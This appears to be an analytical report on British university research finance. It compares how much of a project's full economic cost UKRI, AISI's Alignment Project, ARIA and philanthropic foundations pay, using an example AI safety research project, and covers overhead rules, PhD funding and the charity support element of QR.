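Inflation lowers recovery because UKRI fixes its allowance for rising prices in advance. According to one interviewee, that allowance had been below 1 percent a year, and up to 18 months could pass between costing a project and starting it. UKRI bases the allowance on a measure of prices across the economy, but universities' research costs are largely pay. Exchange rates can also lower recovery. One university had to cover £27,000 because a machine's price in pounds had risen in the 18 months between the application and the award.

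Other costs arise after the award. A postdoc may quit or go on long-term leave, a visa may take months, and a project that runs late needs more support from staff. Universities also pay for administration that is hard to charge to any one grant. At one university, the research office put aside its other work for three months to deal with a UKRI audit. Smaller universities are affected most because they have fewer grants to spread these costs across.

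Under UKRI's payment rules, a university can recover less than 80 percent of its directly incurred costs, such as a postdoc's pay, but not more. UKRI pays 80 percent of what the university actually spends, up to the limit of the grant. If the university spends less than it planned, UKRI pays less, and if it spends more than the grant allows, the university pays all of the excess. Some of Vorley and colleagues' interviewees therefore regarded 80 percent as the best possible case.

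Vorley and colleagues counted how often interviewees raised each cause, not how much money it lost universities. Nearly everyone mentioned inflation, perhaps because prices had recently risen fast, but under-costing may lose universities more over a longer period. Nobody has published a breakdown of the £371 million.

### PhD training

Universities recovered 44.2 percent of the cost of training and supervising PhD students in 2024-25, up from 42.7 percent the year before. The Office for Students puts the cost at £3,151 million and the income at £1,392 million. The shortfall of £1,759 million is much larger than the shortfall on research council work. The cost per full-time student was roughly £40,000 a year and the income was less than £18,000, though both figures are slightly too high because the student count omits some smaller institutions. The figures cover all PhD students, not only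 those UKRI supports.

The exclusion of PhD students "for the time being" in 2004 is still in force. UKRI pays a student's stipend and a standard fee, and the university keeps only the fee. UKRI raised the minimum fee to £5,006 in 2025. At the lower-quartile rates in the earlier example, a student who works in an office accounts for about £15,000 of overhead a year, so the fee covers about a third of the overhead and none of the supervisor's time. In 2020, when recovery was about 50 percent, HEPI blamed UKRI for holding down fees for British students.

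Neither recovery rate includes QR, the block grant. QR and its Northern Ireland equivalent came to £2,102 million in 2024-25. That would not have covered the combined shortfall of £2,859 million on research council work and PhD training, even if universities had spent it on nothing else.

A PhD student is cheaper than a postdoc for a safety group because most of the student's cost doesn't appear in the group's budget. For the university, the student may be the more expensive of the two.

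### UKRI's remedies

UKRI has responded to most of the causes that Vorley and colleagues identified, without changing the 80 percent rate. In July 2026, it addressed under-costing in a position statement, *Accurately costing projects to improve research financial sustainability*. UKRI tells applicants to include the full cost and all the staff time that a project needs, calls the belief that assessors favour cheaper proposals misleading, and promises better training and guidance for assessors.

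The statement gives research offices something to show an academic who wants to put down 2 percent of their time. It is unlikely to stop academics understating their time, because reviewers still see the costs, UKRI still wants value for money, and many funding calls have an upper limit. An academic whose project costs more than the limit can either plan less work or pretend that the same work will take less time. Vorley and colleagues had suggested a firmer measure, in which UKRI would publish the time it expects a lead academic to commit, for example 20 to 40 percent on a £1.3 million project. Some universities have set their own minimum, requiring the lead academics on a grant to commit at least 20 percent of their time between them.

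UKRI announced in 2025 that it does not expect matched funding by default. Research offices can now refuse requests for it more easily, but UKRI can still require it in particular calls, and anxious applicants can still offer it.

UKRI has raised its yearly inflation allowance from 0.81 percent to 2.48 percent. If a university's costs rise by 4 percent a year, the old allowance would reduce recovery from 80 percent to about 73 percent three years after the costing, while the new one would reduce it to between 76 and 77 percent. The higher allowance is probably the most valuable of the remedies when prices are rising quickly, but it does not correct a budget that was too low to begin with. Vorley and colleagues also raised the possibility of letting universities update their costs when they win a grant, to account for price rises between application and award, but UKRI's list of measures for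 2026 does not include this.

New grant conditions in April 2026 allow UKRI to pay for support that a disabled researcher turns out to need after the project has started, even if the cost exceeds the grant. Universities previously paid for this themselves. The amounts are likely to be small nationally but could matter a great deal to a team of three.

UKRI also limited extensions without extra money to six months in total, unless the reason is personal, such as illness or parental leave. Shorter extensions mean less unpaid support from the university. However, the limit applies to recruitment and visa delays, which interviewees had named as common causes of late projects. A safety group that waits eight months for an overseas postdoc's visa may lose two months of research.

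Efforts to improve PhD funding have so far done little to help universities recover their costs. UKRI raised the minimum stipend by 8 percent in 2025-26 and 4.6 percent in 2026-27, but that money goes to the student. If a university matches the higher stipend for students it funds itself, its costs rise. UKRI has promised to improve the fee during the current spending period and has commissioned a study of its effects.

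Some of these measures also make grants more expensive for UKRI. If the lead academic on the safety project budgets 10 percent of their time instead of 2 percent, UKRI pays £216,000 instead of £195,500, and a fixed budget funds about 9 percent fewer such projects.

### Should UKRI pay 100 percent?

David Coombe, who was director of research at the London School of Economics, argues for full funding in his foreword to Olive's report. He says that funders ask for more research than they are willing to pay for, and that universities can rarely refuse grants that serve their mission and reputation. Each grant puts more strain on the university, so more research money on the same terms could make matters worse.

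Full funding would also let universities spend more of their block grant as they choose, which ministers gave as a reason for raising the rate in 2004. Hillman makes the more political argument that large transfers between teaching and research fit badly with a system in which the two now have separate ministers, departments and regulators.

The argument against paying 100 percent is that a fixed budget would fund a fifth fewer projects of the same cost. If EPSRC spent all of its £292 million for applicants' own proposals in 2026-27 on projects costing £270,000 each, it could fund about 1,350 at 80 percent and about 1,080 at 100 percent. To fund the original number at 100 percent, it would need another £73 million, or 25 percent more.

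The reduction could be larger than a fifth. If universities actually recover only 69.8 percent of their costs, paying the full cost from the same budget would reduce the amount of research by about 30 percent. Raising actual recovery to the official 80 percent would reduce it by about 13 percent.

On the other hand, universities would no longer have to contribute £73 million to EPSRC's projects, and they could spend that money on other research. If they did, the total amount of research would stay the same, but universities would choose more of it. A university with a comfortable surplus might use its share to hire researchers, while one that was short of money would probably use it to cover its deficit. The argument that a higher rate would reduce the amount of research is therefore strongest when universities are poor, which is also when they most need the higher rate.

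Not everyone in universities wanted a higher rate. One vice-chancellor told Corbyn in 2008 that he would rather have separate capital funding, because he could spend it where the university needed it without academics claiming that their grants had earned it.

In its October 2025 white paper on post-16 education and skills, the UK government promised to improve cost recovery and accepted that it might then fund less research, though on a sounder financial footing. It did not estimate the reduction or promise to raise the 80 percent rate. The improvements it listed to UKRI grants were the 2025 changes on equipment and matched funding, and in return it asked universities to cost their grants accurately and avoid taking on too much. It also wants universities to specialise, so the reduction may fall mainly on those that do less research. Most of the white paper's plans for higher education apply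 only to England, but changes to UKRI's policies apply across the United Kingdom.

Hillman thinks the government has not said enough about who would lose, and he lists regional research, openings for new researchers and discoveries that nobody would make. He also doubts that universities believe their own figures. If every grant loses as much money as the costing system implies, some universities should be turning grants down, but he has found only one that refused major new research projects, and only temporarily.

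## What public AI safety grants pay towards full cost

The 80 percent rule covers only some of the public money for AI safety research. The Systemic AI Safety Grants followed it, but ARIA and AISI's later Alignment Project each pay 100 percent of the costs they consider eligible. Even so, under the simplest terms each offers, the £270,000 safety project in the earlier example would receive less from either than from UKRI.

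### Grants on research council terms

AISI ran the Systemic AI Safety Grants with EPSRC and Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports businesses. The two UKRI bodies managed peer review and AISI chose the winners. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of answers for applicants, UKRI's standard terms applied and universities had to follow EPSRC's rules on costs. The grants therefore paid 80 percent of a project's full economic cost.

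The same rate applied to work that a university contracted out. If a software company charged £30,000, the grant would cover £24,000 and the university would have to find the other £6,000 in cash. Cash is harder to find than a share of an academic's time, because the university already pays the academic.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* notice lists grants of up to £200,000 over 12 months, but the answers for applicants describe that figure as a budget limit. If £200,000 was the most AISI would pay, the largest project could cost £250,000 and the university would have to find £50,000. If it was a limit on the full economic cost, a university could receive at most £160,000 and would have to find £40,000. UKRI's current call on explainable AI, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, avoids this ambiguity by giving both the maximum project cost, £602,500, and the amount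 UKRI pays towards it, £482,000.

The Systemic grants also had stricter conditions on overruns than ordinary UKRI grants, which could be extended by up to six months. AISI and UKRI allowed no extensions except in exceptional circumstances covered by equality law, and the university had to pay for any overrun. If a postdoc on a 12-month project arrives three months late, the university can either stop the work early or pay for the last three months itself, which would cost about £13,750 at the salary in the earlier example.

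New staff were likely to start late. Shortlisted applicants had to send detailed budgets by 9 January 2025, AISI planned to announce its decisions in the middle of the month, and projects were due to start on 5 February. Three weeks is too short to advertise a post, let alone for the person hired to work out their notice. Universities also had to report every quarter and tell the project officer at once if spending differed from the plan by more than 5 percent of the year's funding, which could easily happen if a postdoc started two months late.

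It is unclear what share of full economic cost the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund pays, because neither the fund's page nor the institute's announcement, *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, gives an overhead rate. In that announcement, about three months after launching the fund, the institute acknowledged that budgeting had confused applicants, and it released guidance on eligible costs. The fund closed to applications on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts.

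### Why 100 percent of eligible costs is less than full cost

A funder decides which costs are eligible. If it excludes some of the costs in the university's full economic cost, the university will have a shortfall even if the funder pays all the eligible costs.

For the Alignment Project, the eligible direct costs are pay, materials and minor equipment, software and computing, and travel. For overhead, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets a university claim nothing, claim 20 percent of its labour costs, or submit its own calculation for the institute to review.

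The safety project has labour costs of £132,000, counting the postdoc and the lead academic. The 20 percent option therefore provides £26,400 towards overhead that the university puts at £110,000. With the £160,000 of direct costs, the grant comes to £186,400, or 69 percent of the full economic cost, whereas UKRI would pay £216,000.

The 20 percent option provides £12,000 a year for each full-time researcher, while the university in the example charges £50,000. At the University of Cambridge's higher rates, the grant is still £186,400, so the share of full cost it covers falls to 61 percent. A flat rate does not vary with the cost of a university's buildings and services, so the most expensive universities have the largest shortfalls.

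If AISI accepted the university's full calculation, it would pay £270,000 and leave no shortfall. However, AISI wants overhead to include only what will "directly impact and support the project". The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) gives examples such as office rent, utilities, shared IT, and administrative support from personnel, finance and legal staff. A TRAC overhead rate covers these, but it also covers the cost of failed grant applications, redundancy payments and the margin for investment. A strict reviewer could object to any of these last three, since it is hard to show that they support the project.

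The university would receive more from AISI than from UKRI if AISI allowed more than £56,000 of overhead, which is just over half of what the university calculated. Added to the direct costs of £160,000, £56,000 would bring the grant to the £216,000 that UKRI would pay.

Some direct costs may also be ineligible. AISI pays for staff time that has a full audit trail, whereas UKRI accepts an estimate of the lead academic's time. If the university kept no record of the academic's hours and AISI refused to pay for them, the 20 percent option would yield £160,000, or 59 percent of the full cost. The university could prevent this by having the academic fill in timesheets.

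AISI also deducts the expected value of equipment at the end of the project. If a group bought a GPU server for £20,000 and could sell it for an assumed £12,000 when the project finished, AISI would pay £8,000, whereas UKRI would pay £16,000. With AISI funding, the university would have to find the other £12,000 at the start, though it would still own a server worth that much at the end. The guidance also excludes training, contingencies and equipment bought for long-term use.

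There is a good case for a flat rate. TRAC is a British method, but AISI can apply a percentage of labour costs to Edinburgh and Yale alike without checking how each calculates its overhead. A flat rate also lets AISI fund more research with the same budget, since the full economic cost of the safety project is 45 percent more than AISI would pay under the 20 percent option.

For a British university, though, spending from another public budget may offset part of that saving. The science department, which includes AISI, also funds the QR block grant. If the university uses QR to cover its £83,600 shortfall, the department pays for some of the overhead, and the university has less QR for other research.

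### ARIA's terms and the cost of computing

ARIA's flat rate for overheads is slightly higher. Under its eligible expenditure guidance (ARIA, 2026), an organisation can claim overheads of 25 percent of its labour costs and 5 percent of all other costs. For the safety project, these overheads come to £33,000 plus £1,400, so ARIA would pay £194,400 in total, or 72 percent of the full economic cost. A university can instead use its own overhead rate or full economic costing.

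ARIA's *Eligible Expenditure* (2024) already offered the same choice, but the current rules are more explicit. They name TRAC as an acceptable method, which AISI's guidance does not, and they allow ARIA to challenge or reject a calculation that the organisation has not justified. British universities already have TRAC rates and the records behind them, so they are better placed to claim full overhead from ARIA than from AISI. ARIA does not pay a profit margin on grants. This should not affect TRAC's margin for investment, which counts as a cost, although the similar names could cause a dispute.

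The table compares what each funder would pay for the basic safety project and for the version with £200,000 more cloud computing. It does not account for limits on grant length and size, and assumes the funder accepts all the direct costs.

| Terms | Basic project, £270,000 | University finds | With more computing, £470,000 | University finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, 80 percent of full cost | £216,000 (80%) | £54,000 | £376,000 (80%) | £94,000 |
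| Alignment Project, no overhead | £160,000 (59%) | £110,000 | £360,000 (77%) | £110,000 |
| Alignment Project, 20 percent of labour | £186,400 (69%) | £83,600 | £386,400 (82%) | £83,600 |
| ARIA, flat rate | £194,400 (72%) | £75,600 | £404,400 (86%) | £65,600 |
| Alignment Project or ARIA, full overhead accepted | £270,000 (100%) | £0 | £470,000 (100%) | £0 |

UKRI pays more than either flat rate for the basic project, but less than both for the project with more computing. Under a UKRI grant, the university pays a fifth of every cloud bill. The Alignment Project pays the whole bill, and ARIA pays the whole bill plus 5 percent for overhead. In this example, ARIA's flat rate pays more than UKRI once computing and travel cost more than about £114,000, and the Alignment Project's 20 percent option does so once they cost more than £176,000.

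The flat rates also remove a finance office's reason to prefer projects that hire people over projects that rent GPUs. Extra spending on computing doesn't change the shortfall under the Alignment Project's 20 percent option, and it reduces the shortfall by £5,000 for every £100,000 spent under ARIA's flat rate. A group that spends most of its grant on salaries, such as one that works on mathematical theory, fares worst under the flat rates.

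The Alignment Project also provides computing as Amazon Web Services credits. If the group received its extra £200,000 of computing this way, a grant would not have to cover a cloud bill, and the figures for the basic project would apply.

ARIA can also create a shortfall by giving credit for voluntary contributions. In its *Call for proposals* (2025) for part of the Safeguarded AI programme, the agency offered to pay 100 percent of project costs and told applicants that they did not have to contribute, but said it would count a contribution in a proposal's favour if the money improved the quality of the work or got results sooner. Anxious applicants could easily take that as a reason to offer money, as applicants to UKRI have done with matched funding.

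### Which overhead option universities choose

Neither AISI nor ARIA has published how many universities claimed a flat rate, how many submitted their own calculation, or how much of the calculated overhead the funder accepted. AISI must have some of this information, because it shortlisted 101 proposals for full applications, which had to include a budget. The public record of awards gives no breakdown of overhead. The Alignment Project might therefore be paying anywhere from 59 to 100 percent of the full economic cost of a project like the one in the example.

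A university can receive up to £83,600 more for the safety project by submitting its own overhead calculation than by taking the 20 percent option. This should take little extra work, since the research office already calculates the overhead for its UKRI applications. AISI told applicants that asking for more money would not affect their chances if they could justify it.

Universities still have reasons to take the 20 percent. AISI says it can process those applications much faster because it needs no further documents. It reviews a university's own calculation only after the application has succeeded, so a university that submits one doesn't know when it applies how much overhead it will receive. When one applicant asked what breakdown AISI wanted to see, AISI replied that methods varied between institutions and that it would give more detail at the next stage. AISI also says the funding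 agreement is typically not negotiable, so a university that disliked the result of the review might have to accept it or give up the grant.

The lead academic and the finance office may also disagree about how much overhead to request. Grants from the Alignment Project normally stop at £1 million, including overhead. If costs are split as in the basic project, a £1 million grant that pays full overhead covers about £590,000 of direct costs, while one with the 20 percent option covers about £860,000. An academic planning a large project would rather spend the difference on a second postdoc than on overhead such as the library. AISI does consider larger grants, which eases the conflict for some applicants.

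Other government schemes with similar rules suggest how a review might go. The cost guidance from UKTIN, a telecoms innovation network, offers the same choice of no overhead, 20 percent of labour or a calculated figure, but rules out full overhead recovery. Another set of government rules, *guidance note e overheads*, allows only overhead additional to an organisation's usual costs, and rejects claims above 20 percent that do not show this. Most of a university's overhead would fail that test, because the library and finance office would exist without the project.

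AISI's guidance contains no such exclusion, and AISI may be more generous. But its terms appear to come from the same set of documents, written mainly for companies. Part of the wording on overhead matches UKRI's *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations*, which Innovate UK uses for businesses and charities. In the Systemic grants, those rules applied to companies, while universities followed EPSRC's. The Alignment Project gives companies and universities the same guidance, and a reviewer used to company accounts may not know how to assess a TRAC rate.

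### Payment in arrears

The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, so the university spends its own money first and claims it back. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* makes each payment depend on reports on the funded project's milestones. The institute may make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances.

The delay itself costs the university little, and overhead is a far larger problem. Suppose the university receives £186,400 over two years, gets each payment two months after spending the money, and could otherwise earn 5 percent interest (the delay and the interest rate are invented). It is then owed about £15,500 at any time and loses around £1,550 in interest over the project.

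The Challenge Fund's original terms were worse. When AISI launched it in March 2025, it planned to pay at the end of a project, after approving a final report, with part payments along the way in some cases. On the same assumptions, waiting until the end would have cost the university about £9,300 in interest. The university would also have risked AISI finding fault with the report after all the money had been spent. AISI switched to monthly payments after hearing from applicants, and said the change would help smaller organisations in particular.

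Monthly payment reduces that risk but does not remove it. If an Alignment Project team cannot finish its work, AISI and the other funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A university with hundreds of grants can absorb an occasional loss like this, but it may be noticeable in a small university's budget. Each report and claim also takes staff time, which the university has to cover from whatever overhead it receives.

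### Short projects and quick starts

AISI recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for projects in the wider Alignment Project. It told applicants that the shorter period was not a strict limit, but the rules on software licences and equipment in its cost guidance assume projects of that length.

A six-month version of the safety project would bring in £6,600 of overhead under the 20 percent option. The university would still need to check the contract, set up the accounts, handle the claims and write a final report, and much of that work is the same for a short grant as for a long one. Hiring would also be difficult, because few researchers will move to another city for a six-month job, and those who do will soon be looking for the next one.

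Short grants make more financial sense when the university already employs the researcher. If a postdoc's previous grant is about to end, six months of AISI money can pay a salary that the department might otherwise have to cover, or keep a good researcher from leaving. An established safety group with several postdocs can do this more easily than a new academic who has not yet hired anyone.

The timetable favours established groups for the same reason. A winner of an Alignment Project grant has two weeks to sign the funding agreement, and AISI expects the work to begin within two weeks of that. Several applicants pointed out that they could not recruit that quickly. AISI replied that they could build recruitment into the project's timeline or ask for a later start, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire. The start date is therefore more flexible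 than the end date of a Systemic grant, which is fixed.

ARIA's rules discourage universities from hiring early. ARIA will not normally pay costs that an organisation incurs or commits to before the project's official start, even if the agreement has already been signed. Read literally, this could rule out the salary of a postdoc who received a contract a week before that date. A cautious university will wait for the agreement before it makes an offer, so the project will begin without its main researcher.

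The university can also be left with a salary to pay if the lead academic moves. The Alignment Project's agreement is with the university, and AISI says the agreement will end if the applicant leaves for another university during the project. The first university would still employ a postdoc on a fixed-term contract, and would have to find other money or other work for them.

### PhD students

The Alignment Project can pay for a PhD student's work on the funded project, but AISI does not intend it to cover a whole four-year PhD. The longest recommended project lasts 24 months, which leaves two years for someone else to fund. For a six-month project, the university has to find another three and a half years of funding before it can responsibly offer a new student a place.

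The money is more useful for students who already have a studentship or need a few more months to finish one. Students usually cannot lead the application, because AISI requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation. A safety group that wants to train new researchers will need to cover most of the cost with UKRI studentships or funding from a foundation willing to commit for four years.

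## What philanthropic grants pay, and whether they lose money

The main American foundations in AI safety pay all of a project's direct costs but allow a university only about 10 percent for overhead. For the basic two-year safety project in the earlier examples, 10 percent of direct costs is £16,000, while the university puts the overhead at £110,000. The Alignment Project's flat rate would provide £26,400 and ARIA's £34,400. Whether the university loses money on the foundation's grant depends on how much of the £94,000 the grant leaves uncovered it would have spent anyway.

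### Gifts, grants and contracts

A gift comes with few or no conditions. A philanthropic grant pays for a specific piece of research, and the foundation may ask for reports, set an end date and take back unspent money. Under a commercial contract, a company buys research from the university, usually specifies the work and often gains rights to the results.

British universities are charities, which affects what they can charge. The University of Reading's *Pricing policy* states that a university may not use its own funds to cover a shortfall on outside work unless doing so serves its charitable purposes and the interests of the university and its beneficiaries. Safety research that anyone can read should easily meet these conditions, but a private study for one company might not, so a university has good reason to charge the company at least the full economic cost.

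Funders do not always use the word "gift" so strictly. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*, the foundation generally prefers gifts, which need only a simple letter, to grants, which need a signed agreement covering matters such as intellectual property and indemnities. But it pays for a large project as a series of one-year gifts, asks for a narrative and financial report each year, and does not promise the next year's money, so such an award is effectively a philanthropic grant.

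Yearly payment creates a risk for the university. If it gives a postdoc a two-year contract and the foundation stops paying after one year, the university has to find £55,000 for the second year's pay, about three times the overhead it would have received for the whole project. Schmidt Sciences can pay for several years of a postdoc's work upfront if the university shows that it must have the full amount before hiring. A research office with such a rule should tell Schmidt Sciences before accepting the award.

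### What the foundations allow

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, limits a university's overhead to 10 percent of direct costs under its *Policy on Indirect Costs*. It describes this limit as non-negotiable in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. It typically allows organisations other than universities 15 percent.

Schmidt Sciences also limits overhead to 10 percent, but applies the limit to the whole award. A $1 million award can include $100,000 of overhead and $900,000 of direct costs, so overhead can reach 11.1 percent of direct costs. The difference is less than £2,000 on the basic safety project.

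Other philanthropic funders have similar or stricter rules. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, caps indirect costs at 10 percent when it passes on money for a particular university project, under its *Policy on indirect costs*. Wellcome, the largest British research charity, pays British universities no overhead. Under its *Overheads policy*, public block funding is supposed to cover both indirect and directly allocated costs. Read literally, this would mean that Wellcome's grants also don't cover the lead academic's time on a project.

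The table applies these rules to both versions of the safety project. It assumes that the funder accepts every direct cost, except the lead academic's time in the last row.

| Terms | Basic project, £270,000 | University finds | With more computing, £470,000 | University finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of full cost (UKRI) | £216,000 (80%) | £54,000 | £376,000 (80%) | £94,000 |
| Direct costs plus 10 percent | £176,000 (65%) | £94,000 | £396,000 (84%) | £74,000 |
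| Overhead up to 10 percent of the award | £177,800 (66%) | £92,200 | £400,000 (85%) | £70,000 |
| Directly incurred costs only | £138,000 (51%) | £132,000 | £338,000 (72%) | £132,000 |

A university can improve these figures by budgeting carefully. Schmidt Sciences accepts allocated salaries, and Coefficient Giving counts costs as indirect only if the university has not allocated them to a specific project, so proposals to either funder can include the lead academic's time. If an academic leaves out £22,000 of their own pay to make a proposal look cheaper, the university loses that money and the £2,200 of overhead it would have brought under the 10 percent rule, a total of £24,200.

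How a university accounts for its own GPU cluster also affects what the foundation pays. If the university charges the project £20,000 for using the cluster, that counts as a direct cost and the foundation pays £22,000. If the cluster's cost is included in the estates rate instead, the foundation pays nothing extra.

Schmidt Sciences warns that American tax may apply to grant money that a foreign university spends in the United States, and says it is usually cheaper to pay for trips there from another source. A university can avoid the tax by filing a form showing that it is exempt. Without that exemption, a British group may need other money to send its postdoc to a conference in San Francisco.

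### When a foundation pays more than UKRI

A foundation adds its 10 percent to every direct cost, including cloud computing, while UKRI leaves the university to pay a fifth of everything. The foundation therefore becomes the better payer once direct costs are large enough compared with overhead. If D is the direct costs and O is the overhead, a foundation that adds 10 percent to direct costs pays 1.1D and UKRI pays 0.8(D + O). The foundation pays more when:

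1.1D > 0.8(D + O)

0.3D > 0.8O

D > 2.67O

With overhead of £110,000, the crossover is at direct costs of about £293,000. To reach it, the group would need to add £133,000 of computing to the basic project. Under the Schmidt Sciences rule, the multiple is 2.57 and the crossover is at about £283,000.

Because universities charge overhead for each researcher, the crossover depends on spending per researcher. At £50,000 of overhead a year, a full-time researcher would need direct costs of about £133,000 a year to reach it. The postdoc's pay accounts for £55,000 of that, leaving £78,000 for computing and other expenses. Theorists won't spend that much, but a group that trains models might.

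The £50,000 rate is lower than most real ones, and a higher rate raises the crossover. At the University of Cambridge's published rates, the crossover would be about £175,000 of direct costs per researcher a year. The computing-heavy project would fall just short of that, with UKRI paying about £404,000 and the foundation still paying £396,000.

The result can also depend on whether the funder classifies a cloud provider as a supplier or a subcontractor. Coefficient Giving does not let universities charge overhead on money they pass to subcontractors. Universities normally treat cloud companies as suppliers, but if the foundation treated the extra £200,000 of computing as a subcontract, it would pay £376,000, the same amount as UKRI.

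### Why foundations limit overhead

Medical research charities say they refuse to pay overhead because of what their donors expect. The Institute of Cancer Research in London writes in *Create a sustainable funding model for research in universities* that people who give to cancer research want their money to go to research. The institute thinks this is appropriate, even though it has to cover the costs that the charities leave out. The explanation fits a charity with a million small donors better than it fits a foundation with one or two very rich ones.

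A foundation with a fixed budget has a simpler reason not to pay the full cost, which is that it can fund more projects. With £10 million, it could pay for 56 projects like the basic one at £176,000 each, or 37 at the full £270,000. When British universities were starting to calculate their full costs, a commentary in Times Higher Education warned that funders who moved from paying the marginal cost of research to paying all of it would fund less, and added that Wellcome and similar charities did not exist to enrich universities.

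Some funders also suspect that overhead is waste. The University of California attributes this suspicion to the difficulty of connecting indirect costs with any one project. A foundation can see what a postdoc does, but it can't easily tell whether a university's personnel department is twice as large as it needs to be. A published limit on overhead saves the foundation from having to find out. It also simplifies negotiation, because a research office cannot expect special treatment if no university gets any.

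Universities reply that indirect costs are real even when they are hard to trace. Imperial College London's *Why Indirect Costs on Research Grants are Essential for Universities* argues that research projects cannot succeed without them. Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, made a similar case to other funders in 2015. The University of California quotes him on "the overhead fiction", in which everyone involved pretends that non-profit organisations can run on less overhead than they need. Judging charities by how little they spend on administration may reward the less effective ones.

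The reply shows that overhead should be more than zero, but not that a foundation should pay the TRAC rate. That rate includes failed grant applications to other funders and a margin for investment, and a foundation can reasonably ask why it should pay for either. On the other hand, 10 percent is the same at every university whatever its costs, and nothing in the foundations' rules ties it to what a British project needs. For a postdoc in an office at Cambridge, the estates charge alone would use up nearly all of the £16,000.

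### Public support for charity-funded research

In Britain the government pays some of the overhead that charities don't cover. It created the Charity Research Support Fund in 2006 with £135.5 million a year, and planned to raise this to £270 million by 2010-11, according to the ICR. The fund is now the charity support element of QR, the block grant for English universities. It is £223 million for 2026-27 and has still not reached the original target.

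UKRI's *QR Charity Support Fund technical guide* sets out the formula:

1. Take each university's eligible research income from charities, including studentships, in each of the four most recent years.
2. Multiply it by 1.12 for a university in inner London, 1.08 in outer London and 1 elsewhere.
3. Average the four years.
4. Divide the fund among universities in proportion to those averages.

The formula includes income from foundations and other charities outside the UK, provided the university won it through an open competitive process. Research England also generally requires peer review. It makes a narrow exception for urgent research, but the charity must arrange the exception in advance.

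The notes to *Finance record 2022/23* (2023), from HESA, the agency that collects statistics on British higher education, set out the detailed tests. A foreign funder must have purposes that are exclusively charitable under English law. Universities can usually rely on its charitable status in its own country, but they should look more closely at borderline bodies, such as groups that campaign for political change. An AI governance group that takes money from an advocacy organisation may therefore need to check whether the funder meets the tests.

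The competition test is the harder one for a philanthropic AI safety grant to meet. HESA normally expects that several universities could compete and that external reviewers judged the winning proposal the best. A grant without an open call can still qualify if the charity took outside expert advice and either was known to welcome rival applications or had good reason to consider only a few universities. Awards from the Schmidt Sciences call should therefore count if outside experts reviewed the proposals, but a grant should not count if a foundation's staff arranged it with one academic using only their own judgement.

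Whether a grant counts as charity funding also depends on which body pays the university. Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants to other funders, including the Good Ventures Foundation and funds held at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so a university has to check the status of the one that made the award. Schmidt Sciences prefers to pay all of a joint project's money to the lead institution, which passes on the partners' shares. If the lead is an American university, a British partner's share does not count, because HESA does not treat overseas universities as charities. Philanthropic money in the Alignment Project presumably doesn't count either, since universities receive it from a government institute.

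In 2008 universities received 33p from the fund for every £1 of charity income, and they now receive 18p, according to *The Charity Research Support Fund* (Richards, 2025). Richards works for the Institute of Cancer Research, which is campaigning for more money, but the rate fell because charities' spending outgrew the fund. Their spending more than doubled between the fund's creation and 2023, while the fund has grown only a little since 2017, by £6 million in 2018-19, £15 million in 2022-23 and about £4 million in 2026-27.

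Even 18p makes a large difference to the comparison with UKRI. If the £176,000 grant for the basic project counts, it brings in about £31,700 of charity support, for a total of £207,700. That is 77 percent of the full economic cost and only £8,300 less than UKRI would pay. The computing-heavy project brings in about £71,300, for a total of £467,300, almost the full cost. The crossover with UKRI falls from 2.67 times overhead to about 1.6 times, because the formula applies to all charity income, including money paid straight to a cloud company.

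UKRI grants also attract some extra public money. Research England distributes £85 million of capital funding in proportion to research council income. That is roughly 3p for each £1 of that income, or about £7,000 on the £216,000 grant. Universities can spend it only on maintaining existing facilities.

Charity support arrives over several years, because each year's income affects four annual allocations. A finance office that counts only the foundation's payment will overstate the shortfall. However, the university may not receive the full £31,700 if auditors decide that the competition was not open enough.

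The charity support fund has a fixed budget, so when one university wins more charity income, it gets a larger share and the others get less. If every English university doubled its philanthropic income, the fund would pay out the same total and the rate would fall to about 9p.

The Institute of Cancer Research wants to limit how much of a university's charity income counts towards its share of the fund, because three institutions receive 44 percent of the money. Richards suggests a limit of either £70 million or £100 million a year. A university already above the limit would get no extra support from the fund if its safety group won another foundation grant. The government has not adopted the proposal, although Research England is reviewing its block funding for research until 2030. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own equivalents of the fund.

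### Recovery on charity and foundation money

Universities in England and Northern Ireland recovered 55.8 percent of the full economic cost of research for UK charities in 2024-25, according to the Office for Students. The work cost £2,107 million and brought in £1,175 million. The recovery rate was up from 55.6 percent the year before and was 14 percentage points lower than the rate for research councils.

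The income figure leaves out charity support, which the published accounts include with the rest of QR. Adding the whole £219 million that the fund paid at the time would raise recovery to about 66 percent. That is slightly too high, because some of the support was for grants from overseas charities.

Richards reports that the Institute of Cancer Research recovers 57 percent of the cost of its charity-funded work. The institute must therefore find another 43p for every £1 of cost, which is about 75p for every £1 it receives. Richards mistakenly gives the gap as 43p for every £1 received. The institute's annual shortfall is £26 million, and its £8.7 million of charity support covers a third of that.

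The 55.8 percent recovery rate is weak evidence about AI safety grants from American foundations, because it covers only UK charities, many of which pay no overhead. The Office for Students counts overseas charities as "industry", along with British and foreign companies, public corporations and various other sponsors. Recovery in that category was 76.5 percent, and nobody publishes a separate rate for foundations.

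A grant that adds 10 percent to direct costs recovers 76.5 percent of the full economic cost only if direct costs are about 2.3 times overhead. Few projects that spend most of their money on salaries have a ratio close to that, so companies probably pay a larger share of costs than the category's average and foundations a smaller one. Without charity support, a typical foundation grant for a postdoc probably recovers between 60 and 70 percent of its full economic cost.

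### Average cost and additional cost

A grant can pay less than full economic cost without leaving the university with less cash. The full economic cost of the basic project includes an average share of everything the university spends on supporting research. The additional cost, which is the amount the project adds to the university's spending, is usually much lower for a single grant.

Under the 10 percent rule, the foundation pays £176,000 for the basic project. The university spends £138,000 on the postdoc, computing and travel, leaving £38,000 towards the lead academic's time and the overhead. The costing system values those two at £132,000, but the university loses money only if the grant raises its spending on them by more than £38,000.

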